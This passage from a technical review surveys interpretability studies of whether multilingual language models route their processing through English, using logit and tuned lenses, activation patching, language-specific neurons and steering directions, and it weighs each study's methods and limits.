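p_ℓ = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ)).

- h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, usually at the last token of the prompt.
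- norm is the model's final normalization, which rescales the state.
- U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary.
- p_ℓ gives the probability of each token if the model had to answer at layer ℓ.

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and the quotation mark that opens the Chinese answer. The last layer correctly ranked "花" (flower) first. In the middle layers, the logit lens ranked the English word "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English.

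### English before Chinese in Llama 2

Llama 2's training text is 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, but the Chinese portion still contains 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to handle simple tasks. Wendler and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on translating a word, repeating a word, and filling in a missing word. In one fill-in sentence, the missing word was "ball", described as something used "to play sports like soccer and basketball".

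The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and many tokens belong to several languages. "An", for instance, occurs in English, French and German. So the researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They also tested German, French and Russian, and discarded words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

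On the translation and missing-word tasks, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and overtook it near the end. When translating into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases.

| Layers | Uncertainty over the next token | Token energy | Likelier language |
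| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, complete uncertainty would be about 15 bits, so the lens finds almost nothing in the first phase. Token energy, E, measures how much of a state the output matrix can read:

E² = average of cos²(state, token vector) ÷ average of cos²(token vector, token vector).

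When E is 20%, E² is 0.04, so the average squared cosine between a state and a token vector is 1/25 of the average between two token vectors. Most of the state points in directions that barely affect the lens's output.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts that are biased towards English. On their account, early layers assemble tokens into words and larger units, middle layers represent the concept along with the context and the target language, and late layers select a word. They still call English a pivot, but in a semantic rather than purely lexical sense.

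A state can decode as English without containing anything specific to English. Suppose a state has one coordinate for the concept of a flower and another for language, where positive values mean English. Let the row of U for "flower" be (1, 0.5) and the row for "花" be (0.6, −0.8). A middle-layer state of (4, 0) is neutral between the languages, but it gives "flower" a logit of 4 and "花" a logit of 2.4. This makes "flower" about five times as likely, only because its row has a larger concept component. If late layers then add −3 to the language coordinate, the logits become 2.5 and 4.8, and "花" is ten times as likely.

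The part of the state that the output matrix doesn't read could still contain information about English, so low token energy doesn't prove that this part is neutral. The tokenizer may also explain some of the apparent detour through English. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English, while the other languages usually rose after it. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

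### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that the middle layers encode the English word "flower" and later layers translate it into "花". Wendler and colleagues instead propose that the middle layers use a concept space that belongs to no language but lies nearer to English words. The English could also be an artefact of decoding. The model learns its output matrix mostly from English text, so the matrix may give English words higher scores for almost any meaningful state, whatever the middle layers do with that state.

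| Test | Literal translation | Concept space nearer to English | Decoding artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train mostly on another language | Decodes as that language | Decodes as that language | Decodes as that language |
| Decode the same states in another way | English remains | English remains, perhaps more weakly | English may disappear |
| Add a direction for an English word in a middle layer | Later layers use it as an English word | Later layers use its meaning | Little effect on later computation |
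| Compare the arrival of language and content | They arrive together, as a word | They can arrive separately | No prediction |

Training models on different languages, the most obvious test, distinguishes the explanations poorly because the training mixture shapes both the states and the output matrix. Earlier patching experiments don't settle the question either. When Dumas and colleagues averaged states from five languages, the model still produced the right word, but averaging would also have preserved an English word encoded in all of them.

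### Models with other dominant languages

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models process different kinds of data in one common space, which researchers can partly read in the model's dominant language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain combines information from regions for sight, hearing and other senses.

They applied the lens to 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia and added up the token probabilities by language. The middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 leaned towards English on Chinese text. Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, leaned towards Chinese in its middle layers on English text and towards English in its last layers.

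BLOOM, which has a more balanced training mixture, had no clear language in its middle layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Its states for English sentences and their Chinese translations were still more alike than its states for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. Languages can therefore have similar states even when no pivot language can be read from them. This agrees with *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, in which a model trained without English formed the same multilingual middle layers. Even in the model trained on 90% English, some circuits had no group of English features in the late layers.

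A model can also have two candidate pivots. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters:

- Llama 2, whose training text contains 0.1% Japanese
- Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese
- LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese

Many Japanese words take several tokens, so the researchers fed the tokens in one at a time, read each token's probability at the same layer, and multiplied the probabilities. When the answer was Japanese, the middle layers of Llama 2 decoded as English and those of Swallow as a mix of English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent on the repetition and missing-word tasks.

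The middle layers of LLM-jp gave more probability to English when the answer was French and to Japanese when it was Chinese, which would not happen with a single fixed pivot. Shared characters probably don't fully explain this, because the Chinese and Japanese words in the list had different written forms. But a test with two target languages can't show that similarity between languages is the cause. Swallow also didn't fit the pattern when it translated between French and Chinese, since its middle layers gave more probability to Japanese for French answers than for Chinese ones.

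The lean towards a dominant language may affect content as well as wording. Zhong and colleagues also tried a small set of questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the school year begins in Japan. The middle layers favoured answers from the dominant language's culture, and later layers moved towards the answer that fitted the question. The lens can't show whether the later layers used those first answers.

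Newer models still differ in which languages the lens shows. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports many Chinese tokens in Qwen3 and mostly Japanese in CAT-Thinking from the early layers on. The study treats this evidence as suggestive, not causal.

### English words inside code, images and arithmetic

The lens can return English words even when the input is not in a human language. At commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "and" over the code that came next. When LLaVA, a model that combines images and text, processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the token closest to a middle-layer state was the word for the colour in up to about a fifth of cases.

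Wu and colleagues then tested whether such directions affect the output. Python's range function accepts either an end value alone or both a start and an end value. They took 159 calls with only an end value and stopped the model just after the opening bracket. They took the row for "start" from Llama 2's output matrix, subtracted the row for "end", and added the result to the state at layer 17. At the strength that worked best, the model inserted a zero as the start value in 67% of cases.

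This is hard to explain as a decoding artefact. If the added vector had passed through the residual stream to the last layer unchanged, it would have raised the probability of the word "start". The model wrote a zero instead, so later layers must have turned the direction into suitable code. The middle layers can therefore use directions that correspond to English words, at least when a researcher adds them at sufficient strength.

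Arithmetic gives a similar result. Wu and colleagues used English sentences to derive a direction pointing from "three" to "two", then added it when the model was about to complete "4=1+" with 3. At suitable strengths, the model wrote 2 and then added 1 to correct the sum in more than 90% of cases.

### Steering other languages with English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models complete 720 open-ended prompts and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared when they decoded the middle layers. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B.

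Aya was trained on 23 languages and Gemma officially on English alone, so broader training seems to go with less English in the middle layers. But broader training can't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, which are major training languages for both. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Four models are too few to test this, especially since they also differ in design and training data.

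In all four models, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. This counts against literal translation of whole sentences, which would also require English articles and prepositions, but the models may still translate individual content words. Some matches are ambiguous because words such as "water" are the same in Dutch and English.

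For a causal test, Schut and colleagues used steering vectors, which are directions that push a model towards a topic. To steer towards love, for example, they used

v = state for "love" − state for "hate", new state = old state + γ·v,

where γ sets the strength. Steering succeeded if the model used the target word without producing incoherent or repetitive text. Vectors derived from English generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose topic words in an English-centred space, since a neutral one should let vectors from every language work equally well.

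That conclusion doesn't follow if the model represents English inputs more accurately. The concept extracted from a Dutch sentence could then be noisier than the one from an English sentence, even if the concept space is neutral. Wu and colleagues also found that when they steered Llama 3's sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, English "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as their equivalents in the language of the text. The two studies used different models and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

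Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits a neutral space fairly well. Like Dumas and colleagues, they tested whether a state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, using capital cities as the concepts. If it is, mixing an English and a Dutch state for the capital of Canada should keep "Ottawa" and change only the language. Accuracy on the mixed states was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. The models tended to answer in English, but that tendency could come from the last layers, so the city vector itself need not be English.

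### Different probes of the same states

If a model has one latent language, different ways of measuring it should agree. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three probes to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to 27 languages.

The logit lens was one of the three. Another was the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer before it applies the output step:

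corrected state = A_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ.

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the result predicts the model's final state or output. This corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes that this assumption is often false.

The remaining probe, a Gaussian mixture model, ignores the vocabulary. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected states from texts in known languages and fitted a bell-shaped cluster to each language. A new state then gets a probability for every language:

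q(language) = weight × density of its cluster at h ÷ sum of the same product over all languages.

The researchers compared the probes on exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from each layer and passed them to a language classifier. The logit lens gave considerably more probability to English than the tuned lens and the geometric classifier did, and these two mostly favoured the language of the question. The disagreement was especially clear in the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers.

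Both answers can be correct because the probes read different parts of the state. Suppose the flower state (4, 0) has a third coordinate, with a value of 3, that records French input, and every row of the output matrix has a zero in that position. The logit lens still returns "flower" because the third coordinate doesn't affect its output, but a geometric classifier can use that coordinate to identify the state as French. Neither result shows which part of the state the later layers use.

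Each method also has its own weakness:

- The logit lens can misread states in middle layers, and it is sensitive to how the vocabulary divides up words in different languages.
- The tuned lens learns to predict the final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason, since it could turn an English-like state into the Chinese answer and hide the detour they were looking for.
- The geometric classifier may respond to script or tokenization. It also has to distribute its probability among the languages on offer, even if a state is neutral between them or unlike any of the clusters.

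A fitted lens also depends on its training text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses, a related type, to different languages and applied them to the same states. At one layer of Ministral 3 8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token on every prompt. Refitting a lens on more text in the same language changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts. The researchers then decomposed the rows of the output matrix into features that related words can share. In Qwen3.5 9B, the English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts, but at one layer the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on 81% of them. The language of a decoded word can thus change with the lens while much of its meaning stays the same.

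Bayazit and colleagues still found real differences between models. In their controlled translation test, competition from English was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weakest in Apertus, which has more multilingual ability. In the geometric test, Llama 2 pivoted to both English and other languages, Aya 23 moved towards English temporarily, and Apertus pivoted almost entirely to languages other than English. If all the probes had a built-in bias towards English, Apertus should have pivoted to English too.

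OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English, kept its language clusters distinct through almost all of its layers. This doesn't show that it has separate circuits, because a fixed language vector added to otherwise identical concept states would also keep the clusters apart. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and had no known latent language to check the probes against, so their study can establish disagreement but not which answer is right.

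### Patching in four kinds of donor state

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used interventions to separate the output language from the content. They looked for cases where a model translated the same content well between one pair of languages, such as from Hindi into English, but badly between another, such as from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time and only at the first step of generation.

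If the output improves, the copied state may have supplied the content or merely a signal to write in English. The researchers therefore compared four donors in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The table shows the gain when the donor's target was English, in points of chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference translation (here the English one) out of 100.

| Donor | Construction | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
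| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | Successful run on the same text | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | Successful run on a different text | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | Average of all successful runs | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | Average successful state minus average failing state, added to the existing state | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching in activations had little effect, whichever donor prompt they came from. The effect rose suddenly at layer 16 regardless of the donor's text, so the patch must have supplied a general signal to write in English. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair of translation directions. Adding a single direction to the model's activations was enough to switch the output to English, but the features that sparse autoencoders found could not reproduce the switch.

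Content appeared one layer later. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer used pairs with the same target language, so that a patch could improve the translation but not change its language. At layer 17, patching from a matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while patching from a shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35.

The effect was larger on Belebele, a reading test with four answer choices, using questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With matched donors, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about what guessing would achieve. But the answers are letters from A to D, so the state may carry the chosen letter and not the meaning of the passage. The translation effect, though smaller, is better evidence that the state carries meaning.

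Most other target languages took effect later still, around layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two other models.

| Model | Number of layers | English | Content | Specific target language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The change was more gradual in Llama, where English gained influence across layers 10 to 13. The last column is also less reliable than the others because it comes from pairs of closely related languages. In Gemma, the patch produced the donor's language in only 12% of cases for Swedish instead of Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian, and 8% for Russian instead of Ukrainian. The figure reached 44% for more distant pairs, such as Chinese instead of Khmer.

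These experiments add causal evidence to the decoding results. A state at layer 16 switched the model's output to English, which an artefact of the output matrix could not do. The language signal also appeared before the content, which fits poorly with literal translation. An English translation of "fleur" would contain both the language and the concept of a flower, but the signal at layer 16 contained only the language. The model may set the language to English first and translate the content one layer later. The simpler explanation is that language and content are partly separate components, with English favoured for a stretch of layers.

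It is less certain that English is the default. The large gains at layer 16 come from donors with English as the target language, so an English signal in those states is unsurprising. The argument for a default rests on other target languages taking effect later, and on logit-lens readings of prompts with those targets. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 near the end. Some of this probability could come from the English input. A more direct test would be to patch in a donor with a Chinese target at layer 16 and check whether the output moved towards English.

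Qian and Scherrer also describe the early group as high-resource languages in the Latin script, and German appears to be among them. If a German donor can make the output German at about the same layer, the early signal isn't exclusively English.

This could explain an apparent conflict with the earlier patching work. In Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues could transfer an output language such as Italian several layers before the concept. Qian and Scherrer also found a language signal before content, but most languages other than English took effect only after the content. Italian is a high-resource language in the Latin script, so it may belong to the early group. The experiments also differ in other ways. Dumas and colleagues used single words, while Qian and Scherrer used mostly whole sentences, and the studies differ in whether the model could already do the task that received the patch.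 Qian and Scherrer chose translations that had gone badly, many of them into languages such as Kashmiri and Khmer, where English may easily override a weak signal for the intended language.

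## Neurons and directions specific to one language

Qian and Scherrer switched a model's output to English by adding one direction to its residual stream. In normal use, the model's own components must produce this signal, and language-specific neurons are the obvious candidates. Neurons that fire only on French could mark a text as French or raise the scores of French words. If such neurons filled every layer, the network would look like a set of separate modules for each language.

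### Scoring neurons by how often they fire

The most common way to find these neurons comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Their score, language activation probability entropy, measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages. They calculate it as follows:

- Run text in each language through the model, and record the firing rate p_k, the fraction of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
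- Divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates, which gives shares that add up to 1: q_k = p_k / (p_1 + … + p_L).
- Compute the entropy of the shares: H = −(sum over languages of q_k · ln q_k).
- Discard neurons whose firing rate is below a threshold in every language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which is 0.515 in Llama 2 70B.
- Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign each one to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold.

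Suppose a neuron fires on 0.60 of Spanish tokens, 0.03 of Chinese tokens and 0.02 of Japanese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of about 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, with an entropy of about 0.32 nats (natural-logarithm units). A neuron with rates of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.42 has an entropy of about 1.10 nats, almost the maximum for three languages.

The threshold is necessary because the score doesn't depend on how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with activation rates of 0.006, 0.0003 and 0.0002 also scores 0.32, although it hardly ever fires.

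A neuron can also score low when it responds to two languages rather than one. If the Spanish neuron also fires on 60% of Portuguese tokens, adding Portuguese to the test raises its entropy from 0.32 to 0.86, which is still well below the maximum of 1.39 for four languages. Without Portuguese in the test, the neuron would have looked specific to Spanish. The score therefore measures a neuron's specificity only relative to the languages the researchers chose.

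Tang and colleagues tested seven languages, with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. In Llama 2 70B, which has 2.29 million neurons, they selected about 23,000. This total follows from the 1% cut-off, so it isn't evidence that language-specific neurons are rare. English had only 836 of these neurons, while the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. These counts add up to about 34,500, so the average selected neuron belonged to 1.5 languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their selected neurons.

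Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs few neurons of its own because it dominates the training text. Many neurons that matter for English may also fire on other languages, in which case the score excludes them. The low count doesn't show that the model uses little of its capacity for English.

The method selected about 7,000 neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. Each layer of this model has roughly 28,600 neurons, so the method selected about a quarter of the second layer but only about 0.35% of a typical middle layer. The states of translated texts were most similar in the layers with few selected neurons.

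### What a model loses without them

A neuron's high firing rate on one language is only correlational evidence that the model uses it for that language, so Tang and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 2 7B, this mainly raised perplexity in the language whose neurons they had switched off. When they selected neurons by average activation instead of firing rate, the effect was less specific, and switching off Indonesian neurons also harmed the model's Spanish.

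They then had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. With all neurons active, the average rating ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese. The table shows how much each language's rating changed when they switched neurons off.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
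| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

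Each language did worst when its own neurons were switched off, and switching off random neurons made little difference, so the selected neurons matter. But they also affect other languages. Switching off the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as switching off the French ones. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons even lowered the French and Spanish scores by about one point each, slightly more than it lowered the Vietnamese score.

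In one published example, switching off the model's Chinese neurons affected the language and script of its answer but not the content. When asked in simplified Chinese characters to describe reaching the summit of Everest, the model still wrote as an excited climber at the summit, but in traditional characters mixed with English phrases.

### Selecting neurons that identify a single language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activation distinguishes one language from the others. For each neuron, they ranked 3,000 texts, 500 in each of six languages, by the neuron's average activation over the text. A neuron's average precision for French is 1 if the 500 French texts come first, and about 0.17 if the ranking is random. For each language they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest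 average precision, and also the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron that is unusually inactive on French also identifies French.

The two methods examine somewhat different sets of units. In Llama 2 7B, Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons and Tang and colleagues count 352,000, so the larger figure must include units outside the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks. Both studies still found language-specific neurons mostly in the first and last few layers.

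Studies disagree about how much the neurons specific to different languages overlap. In XGLM, a small model, any two languages shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 language-specific neurons, or less than 5%. Random selection would give about 18. French and Chinese shared the most, so the overlap didn't reflect how closely languages are related.

The low overlap partly follows from the method. If a neuron responds equally to French and Spanish, only half of its top 1,000 texts are French, so it ranks below neurons that respond to French alone. Selecting neurons by entropy is more likely to include those that respond to two languages, which may be why Tang and colleagues found so much overlap between Chinese and Japanese. Neither figure is a good measure of how many neurons languages share.

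To test what the neurons do, Kojima and colleagues fixed them at their typical values for a language and had the models generate text without a prompt. The share of texts in the intended language, averaged over six languages, rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, the average rose only from 15% to 36%, and the share for French rose from 2% to 7%.

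Fixing the activations of only the 1,000 highest-ranked Chinese neurons in BLOOM produced Chinese text 1% of the time, while fixing only the 1,000 lowest-ranked, which are the inactive ones, produced it 89% of the time. A model can evidently represent a language partly by keeping certain neurons inactive, and a score based on high firing rates would miss those neurons.

### Recognising, choosing or knowing a language

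A language-specific neuron could help the model recognise the language of its input, choose the language of its output, or store knowledge about the language, such as its vocabulary and grammar. Steering experiments mostly support a role in choosing the output language. Llama 2 70B answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their usual activity for that language, the share rose to 99%, but the average quality rating rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. The model could already write Indonesian and apparently needed a stronger signal to do so.

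Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, separated input from output more directly. They looked for neurons that move a state towards the common region of the middle layers, and for others that move it back out towards a particular language. Let h be the state just before a feed-forward block, α a neuron's activation, v its output vector, and C the centre of the target region. The neuron's score is

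average over sentences of [cos(h + α·v, C) − cos(h, C)].

For entry neurons (layers 1 to 20), C was the average of the states for English sentences and their translations into the other language. For exit neurons (layers 21 to 32), it was the average state for the other language alone. The table gives results for the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type in Llama 3 8B. Specificity is a correlation ratio that measures how much a neuron's activation depends on whether a sentence is in the given language, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

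| Measure | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity of entry neurons | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Specificity of exit neurons | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Change in answer score without entry neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |

Languages largely share the entry neurons, which bring text into the common region. The exit neurons, which prepare the output, are more language-specific. For Dutch and Italian, 75% of the entry neurons selected for either language were selected for both, compared with 51% of the exit neurons. Tezuka and Inoue propose that the exit neurons include many of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies. This fits the late-layer language features found with transcoders.

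The last row of the table comes from factual questions on which the model originally scored about 0.65 out of 1. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered the scores by at most 0.04, so the entry neurons are important. But Korean and Japanese lost the least, which is puzzling because they start furthest from English and should depend most on neurons that move them closer. Perhaps many entry neurons are needed for any question and only happen to point towards the common region. Switching off the same neurons for English questions would help test this.

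Evidence that these neurons store knowledge is weaker. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) fixed neurons in six models, across 18 languages, at high values taken from reference sentences. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the model. On two tests of commonsense reasoning, the average change ranged from −0.8 to +1.3 points. Gains for single languages reached 10% in some models. But if the neurons stored much of a model's knowledge about a language, amplifying them would probably have a larger or at least more consistent effect.

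The same study reports that amplification shifted models towards the intended language in more than 90% of cases on average. It counts a shift whenever the target-language answer gains any probability relative to the source-language answer, even if the model does not write in the new language. The success rate for Indonesian and Malay stayed near 50% in most models, presumably because the two languages are so similar.

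In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in each of the others. They compared replacing a neuron's activation with its average for the target language and adding that average to the existing activation. With the largest set of neurons, and with the source language's neurons switched off, the model answered in the target language 43% of the time after replacement and 55% after addition. It was easier to make the model answer in well-represented languages such as German and Chinese than in languages with less training text. A language classifier judged the answers, so the percentages don't measure whether the answers made sense.

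Suppressing a language is harder than it might seem from these figures. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the English neurons, only a few answers to English questions changed language, to Spanish, French or Russian. When they also switched off the French neurons, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian. Switching off the neurons for more languages led to answers in Arabic, Chinese, Thai or Vietnamese. The model seems to rank the possible output languages, and the neurons seem to adjust that ranking. Some answers stayed in English throughout, so the selected neurons aren't the only source of the English signal.

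### Directions that reveal a language and directions that change it

Thousands of neurons that each respond to several things can jointly produce a direction that represents French, so a model doesn't need neurons dedicated to the language. Researchers have therefore looked for such directions without first selecting neurons.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, derived directions from the output matrix of three models. To get the direction from English to French, they took translated word pairs, subtracted the output vector of each English word from that of its French equivalent, and averaged the differences. They compared two directions v and w with an adjusted dot product,

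v · Σ⁻¹ · w,

where Σ is the covariance of all the output vectors. The adjustment gives less weight to dimensions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot. A result near zero suggests that changing one property should leave the other alone.

Their eight languages, all Germanic or Romance, gave 28 such directions. Directions with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular anyway, so the exceptions are more interesting. The directions also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, which had not been used to construct them.

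Adding a direction raised the score of the target-language word relative to its source-language equivalent, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. The English-to-French direction, for example, comes from the same output vectors that turn the final state into logits, so adding it favours French words almost by definition. The researchers found that control over longer generated text was limited and depended heavily on tokenization and context.

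Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, achieved much better control with directions from inside the network. He collected states for sentences and their translations, found the main directions in which the states varied, and chose the one that best separated the two languages. With d as that direction, Δ as the average distance between the languages along it, and μ as the average state over both languages, he used two interventions:

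- steering: new state = h + α·Δ·d
- removal: new state = h − ((h − μ)·d)·d

Qwen 3.5 2B normally produced no Chinese characters when prompted in English. Steering at layer 18 of 24 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size. Steering also worked between English and Spanish, which use the same alphabet, and in Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, it turned a Spanish refusal of a harmful request into an English refusal.

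However, a strength of 5 is five times the normal distance between the languages, and the outputs weren't always faithful. One steered Spanish response began with a misspelled word and asked the user what the query was about. Steering at the last layer often produced repetitive text.

By contrast, removing the Chinese component from Qwen's early or middle layers left the proportion of Chinese characters at its usual 89%, while removing it from the last layer reduced the proportion to 17.6%, with mostly English in its place. The middle layers therefore contain a direction that can change the output language but isn't necessary at any one of those layers. Later layers can presumably recover the language from the rest of the prompt.

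Srivastav interprets the switch to English as the model's default. But his removal formula sets the language coordinate to its average over English and Chinese text, so the result shows that a state halfway between the two leads to English. The result agrees with Gurgurov and colleagues' finding that English answers are hard to suppress, but a bias in the output matrix could also produce it.

Srivastav's findings probably conflict less with those of Marinov and colleagues than they appear to. Marinov and colleagues used directions from word lists, with a strength of at most 1. Srivastav used directions from sentences and could add several times the normal distance in layers where the rest of the network could still respond. Whether a readable direction controls the output may depend on where it comes from and how strongly a researcher applies it.

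### Whether these neurons help other languages

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adjusting language-specific neurons helps a model apply skills learned in English to languages such as Hindi or Vietnamese, as it should if the model's ability in each language depended on those neurons. They trained two models on English examples of a task and evaluated them in other languages, replacing the activations of the target language's neurons during evaluation. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with neurons selected by entropy. Scores are accuracies for inference (XNLI) and percentages of exactly correct answers for question answering (XQuAD).

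| Task and language | Unchanged | Neurons at their average | Neurons at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Inference, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| Inference, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Question answering, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| Question answering, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| Question answering, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

No setting helped consistently. Training only the selected neurons within the feed-forward blocks made no difference, and training random neurons worked equally well. But Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every condition, which may have left little for the neuron training to improve.

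They suggest that the neurons also contribute to the task, so replacing their activations destroys information. They also question whether setting a neuron to zero really switches it off, because doing so raised perplexity considerably without a matching loss on the tasks. Inference showed no matching loss, but question answering suffered badly. A model has to produce the exact words of an answer in question answering, whereas inference only requires one of three labels. The difference is consistent with these neurons mattering more for handling a language's words than for understanding a sentence.

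The objection to setting neurons to zero is still reasonable. Many current models use activation functions that can return small negative values, so setting an inactive neuron to zero may slightly activate it. The amplification study by Rahmanisa and colleagues appears to show this effect. Setting the English neurons to zero while a model processed Indonesian shifted the model towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, although switching them off should have shifted it away from English.

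Mondal and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high percentile instead of zero, and this method chose largely different neurons. Because it doesn't require a neuron to be less active in other languages, it may have picked neurons that are active in all of them. The mismatch therefore may not undermine the idea of language-specific neurons.

The choice of cut-off is a more serious problem, because it is arbitrary and can reverse which of two languages appears to have more dedicated neurons. When Gurgurov and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy scores in Llama 3.1, they found 617 for Maltese and 681 for Chinese. When they kept the lowest 5%, they found 5,043 for Maltese and 2,286 for Chinese.

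Gurgurov and colleagues replied directly to the negative result on transfer. In their experiments, activating language neurons left most scores unchanged or improved them modestly, by up to 10% to 20%. They attribute the difference to a wider choice of languages, to using models not trained on the tasks, and to adding activations instead of replacing them. The last explanation is plausible because addition preserves variation that may carry information about the task.

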